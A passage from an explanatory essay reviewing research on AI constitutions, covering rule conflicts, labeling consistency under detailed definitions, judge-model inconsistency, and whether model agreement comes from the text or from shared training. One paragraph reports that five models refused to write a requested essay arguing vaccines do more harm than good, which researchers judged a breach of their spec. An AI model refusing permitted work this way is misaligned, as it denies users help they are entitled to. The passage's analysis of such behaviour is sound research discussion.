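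The study also shows that a document can settle most apparent conflicts between its rules. When the researchers let the model report conflicts without justifying them, it listed 221, and the reviewers confirmed only three. Exceptions, worked examples or the ranking of the rules resolved most of the others. Five conflicts among 405 rules is few, but the method only finds pairs of rules that no answer can satisfy together. It would miss a single vague rule that two readers apply differently, as the graders did with factual accuracy.

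### From one sentence to 300 lines

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tried relying on a single broad principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They had a model compare pairs of answers under this principle, then used its choices to train a chatbot. Human raters judged the chatbot almost as harmless as one trained on a longer list of principles. But more detailed principles gave better control over particular harms, and the researchers warned that the broad principle "offloads important normative questions to an opaque AI model". According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a model works out what is good for humanity from its training data, so it may favor the perspectives most common there.

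Berlin and Swanda, two researchers at Cisco, wanted models to label conversations consistently as harassment, hate speech or nonviolent crime. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), they compared a one-paragraph definition of each category with a long document containing required elements, decision steps, exclusions and worked examples. The harassment document runs to more than 300 lines.

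Six models labeled about 1,200 conversations per category under each version, and the researchers weighted the results to reflect ordinary traffic. Under the short definition of harassment, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about the user's intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations. Under the long document, they disagreed in 0.4, a 57-fold reduction and the largest in the study. GPT-5.4 Nano, the weakest model, improved less and still disagreed with Opus in 5.9 of every 1,000.

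These rates are much lower than in the other experiments, largely because harmful conversations are rare and most ordinary ones are easy to label. The exclusions also narrow the categories, for example by leaving out fiction that has no real target. The models have fewer chances to disagree about a category that covers fewer conversations, so part of the improvement may come from narrower categories rather than clearer ones.

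Berlin and Swanda did not test the parts of their documents separately, so the experiment can't show whether the worked examples helped more than the exclusions. It also doesn't show whether giving reasons helps, the remedy closest to Tribe and Dorf's own proposal. It does show that detailed text can bring models from different companies close to unanimity on most cases.

The detail helped people less than it helped models. Three human annotators and three models read the same documents and labeled 392 conversations from a safety benchmark. For nonviolent crime, the humans failed to reach a unanimous label 30.1% of the time, compared with 8.4% for the models. The researchers found that the human annotators had often reacted to alarming words without working through the decision steps.

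The three strongest models still disagreed 191 times on the ordinary conversations. Berlin and Swanda examined a sample of these cases and found most of them ambiguous. Each model relied on a different passage of the same document, and a human could choose between them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. The researchers had tried to settle this in advance by specifying a "high" or "moderate" level of caution, but the models interpreted those words differently too. Tribe made the same point about the Ninth Amendment, arguing that instructions for interpreting a text must themselves be interpreted.

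Long documents can create a new kind of inconsistency. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that a model may find that an answer breaks a rule when it considers the rule alone, but find no violation when it considers a set that includes the rule. In one test, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it considered that rule alone. The concern is that a model judging a whole constitution at once may apply rules that were meant to be absolute less strictly.

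### Agreement that does not come from the text

If several models apply a principle in the same way, the text may have led them to the same answer, or they may have learned the same habits in training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gave two models 240 questions from its multiple-choice test of whether a model's answers fit a particular constitution. Neither model had seen that constitution, but the one from the Qwen family chose the expected answer 94.2 percent of the time, and the one from the Gemma family 92.9 percent.

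When the Qwen model could read the constitution, its score rose to 98.3 percent, a gain of about 10 questions out of 240. The researchers conclude that the constitution determines the answers well. But the models could find nearly all of those answers without it, so their agreement is weak evidence that the text determined them. The two models probably learned from much of the same material, including many of the same opinions about how an assistant should behave.

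Results from medical ethics support the same conclusion. *MedConstBench* (2026) tested ten models under four constitutions and scored their answers on four principles. Scores for beneficence, or acting for the patient's good, were already high and barely changed from one constitution to another. Scores for autonomy and justice changed the most. Someone who tested only one constitution might have credited it with the high beneficence scores, although the models scored about as well under the other three.

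Using a single model as the judge can hide disagreement about what a rule requires. He and colleagues found that the equality rule, on which the five models disagreed in more than 85 percent of conversations, was the most stable of all 56 rules when one Qwen model applied it under the different instructions. A developer that tested the rule only on that model would have thought it clear. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) therefore measures one reader's uncertainty separately from disagreement between readers.

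Models can also all agree about a text and be wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers thought this broke the Model Spec, under which a model should present views from across the spectrum of opinion. They also cited a worked example in which the model helps with a tobacco company's business plan without moralizing. That example covers the essay if it is described broadly, as helping with lawful requests that some people find objectionable, but not if it is described narrowly, as helping legal businesses. The models' agreement doesn't establish which description is right.

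A better test of neutrality in derivation would use readers with opposed values. Researchers could train or instruct some models to favor employers and others to favor job applicants, then ask them all to summarize the same person's posts, both with and without the same privacy principle. If the models agreed only when given the principle, its text would have produced the agreement. None of the experiments described here used this design, although Berlin and Swanda took a step toward it by using models from different companies, reasoning that models from the same family share biases.

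Even that result would not make the principle neutral in justification. Before Berlin and Swanda wrote their document on harassment, Cisco's public definition, annotation manual and software contradicted one another on whether criticizing a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment. The team debated the question and wrote down a ruling. A clear ruling the other way could have made the models agree just as often, while flagging many more people for criticizing politicians.
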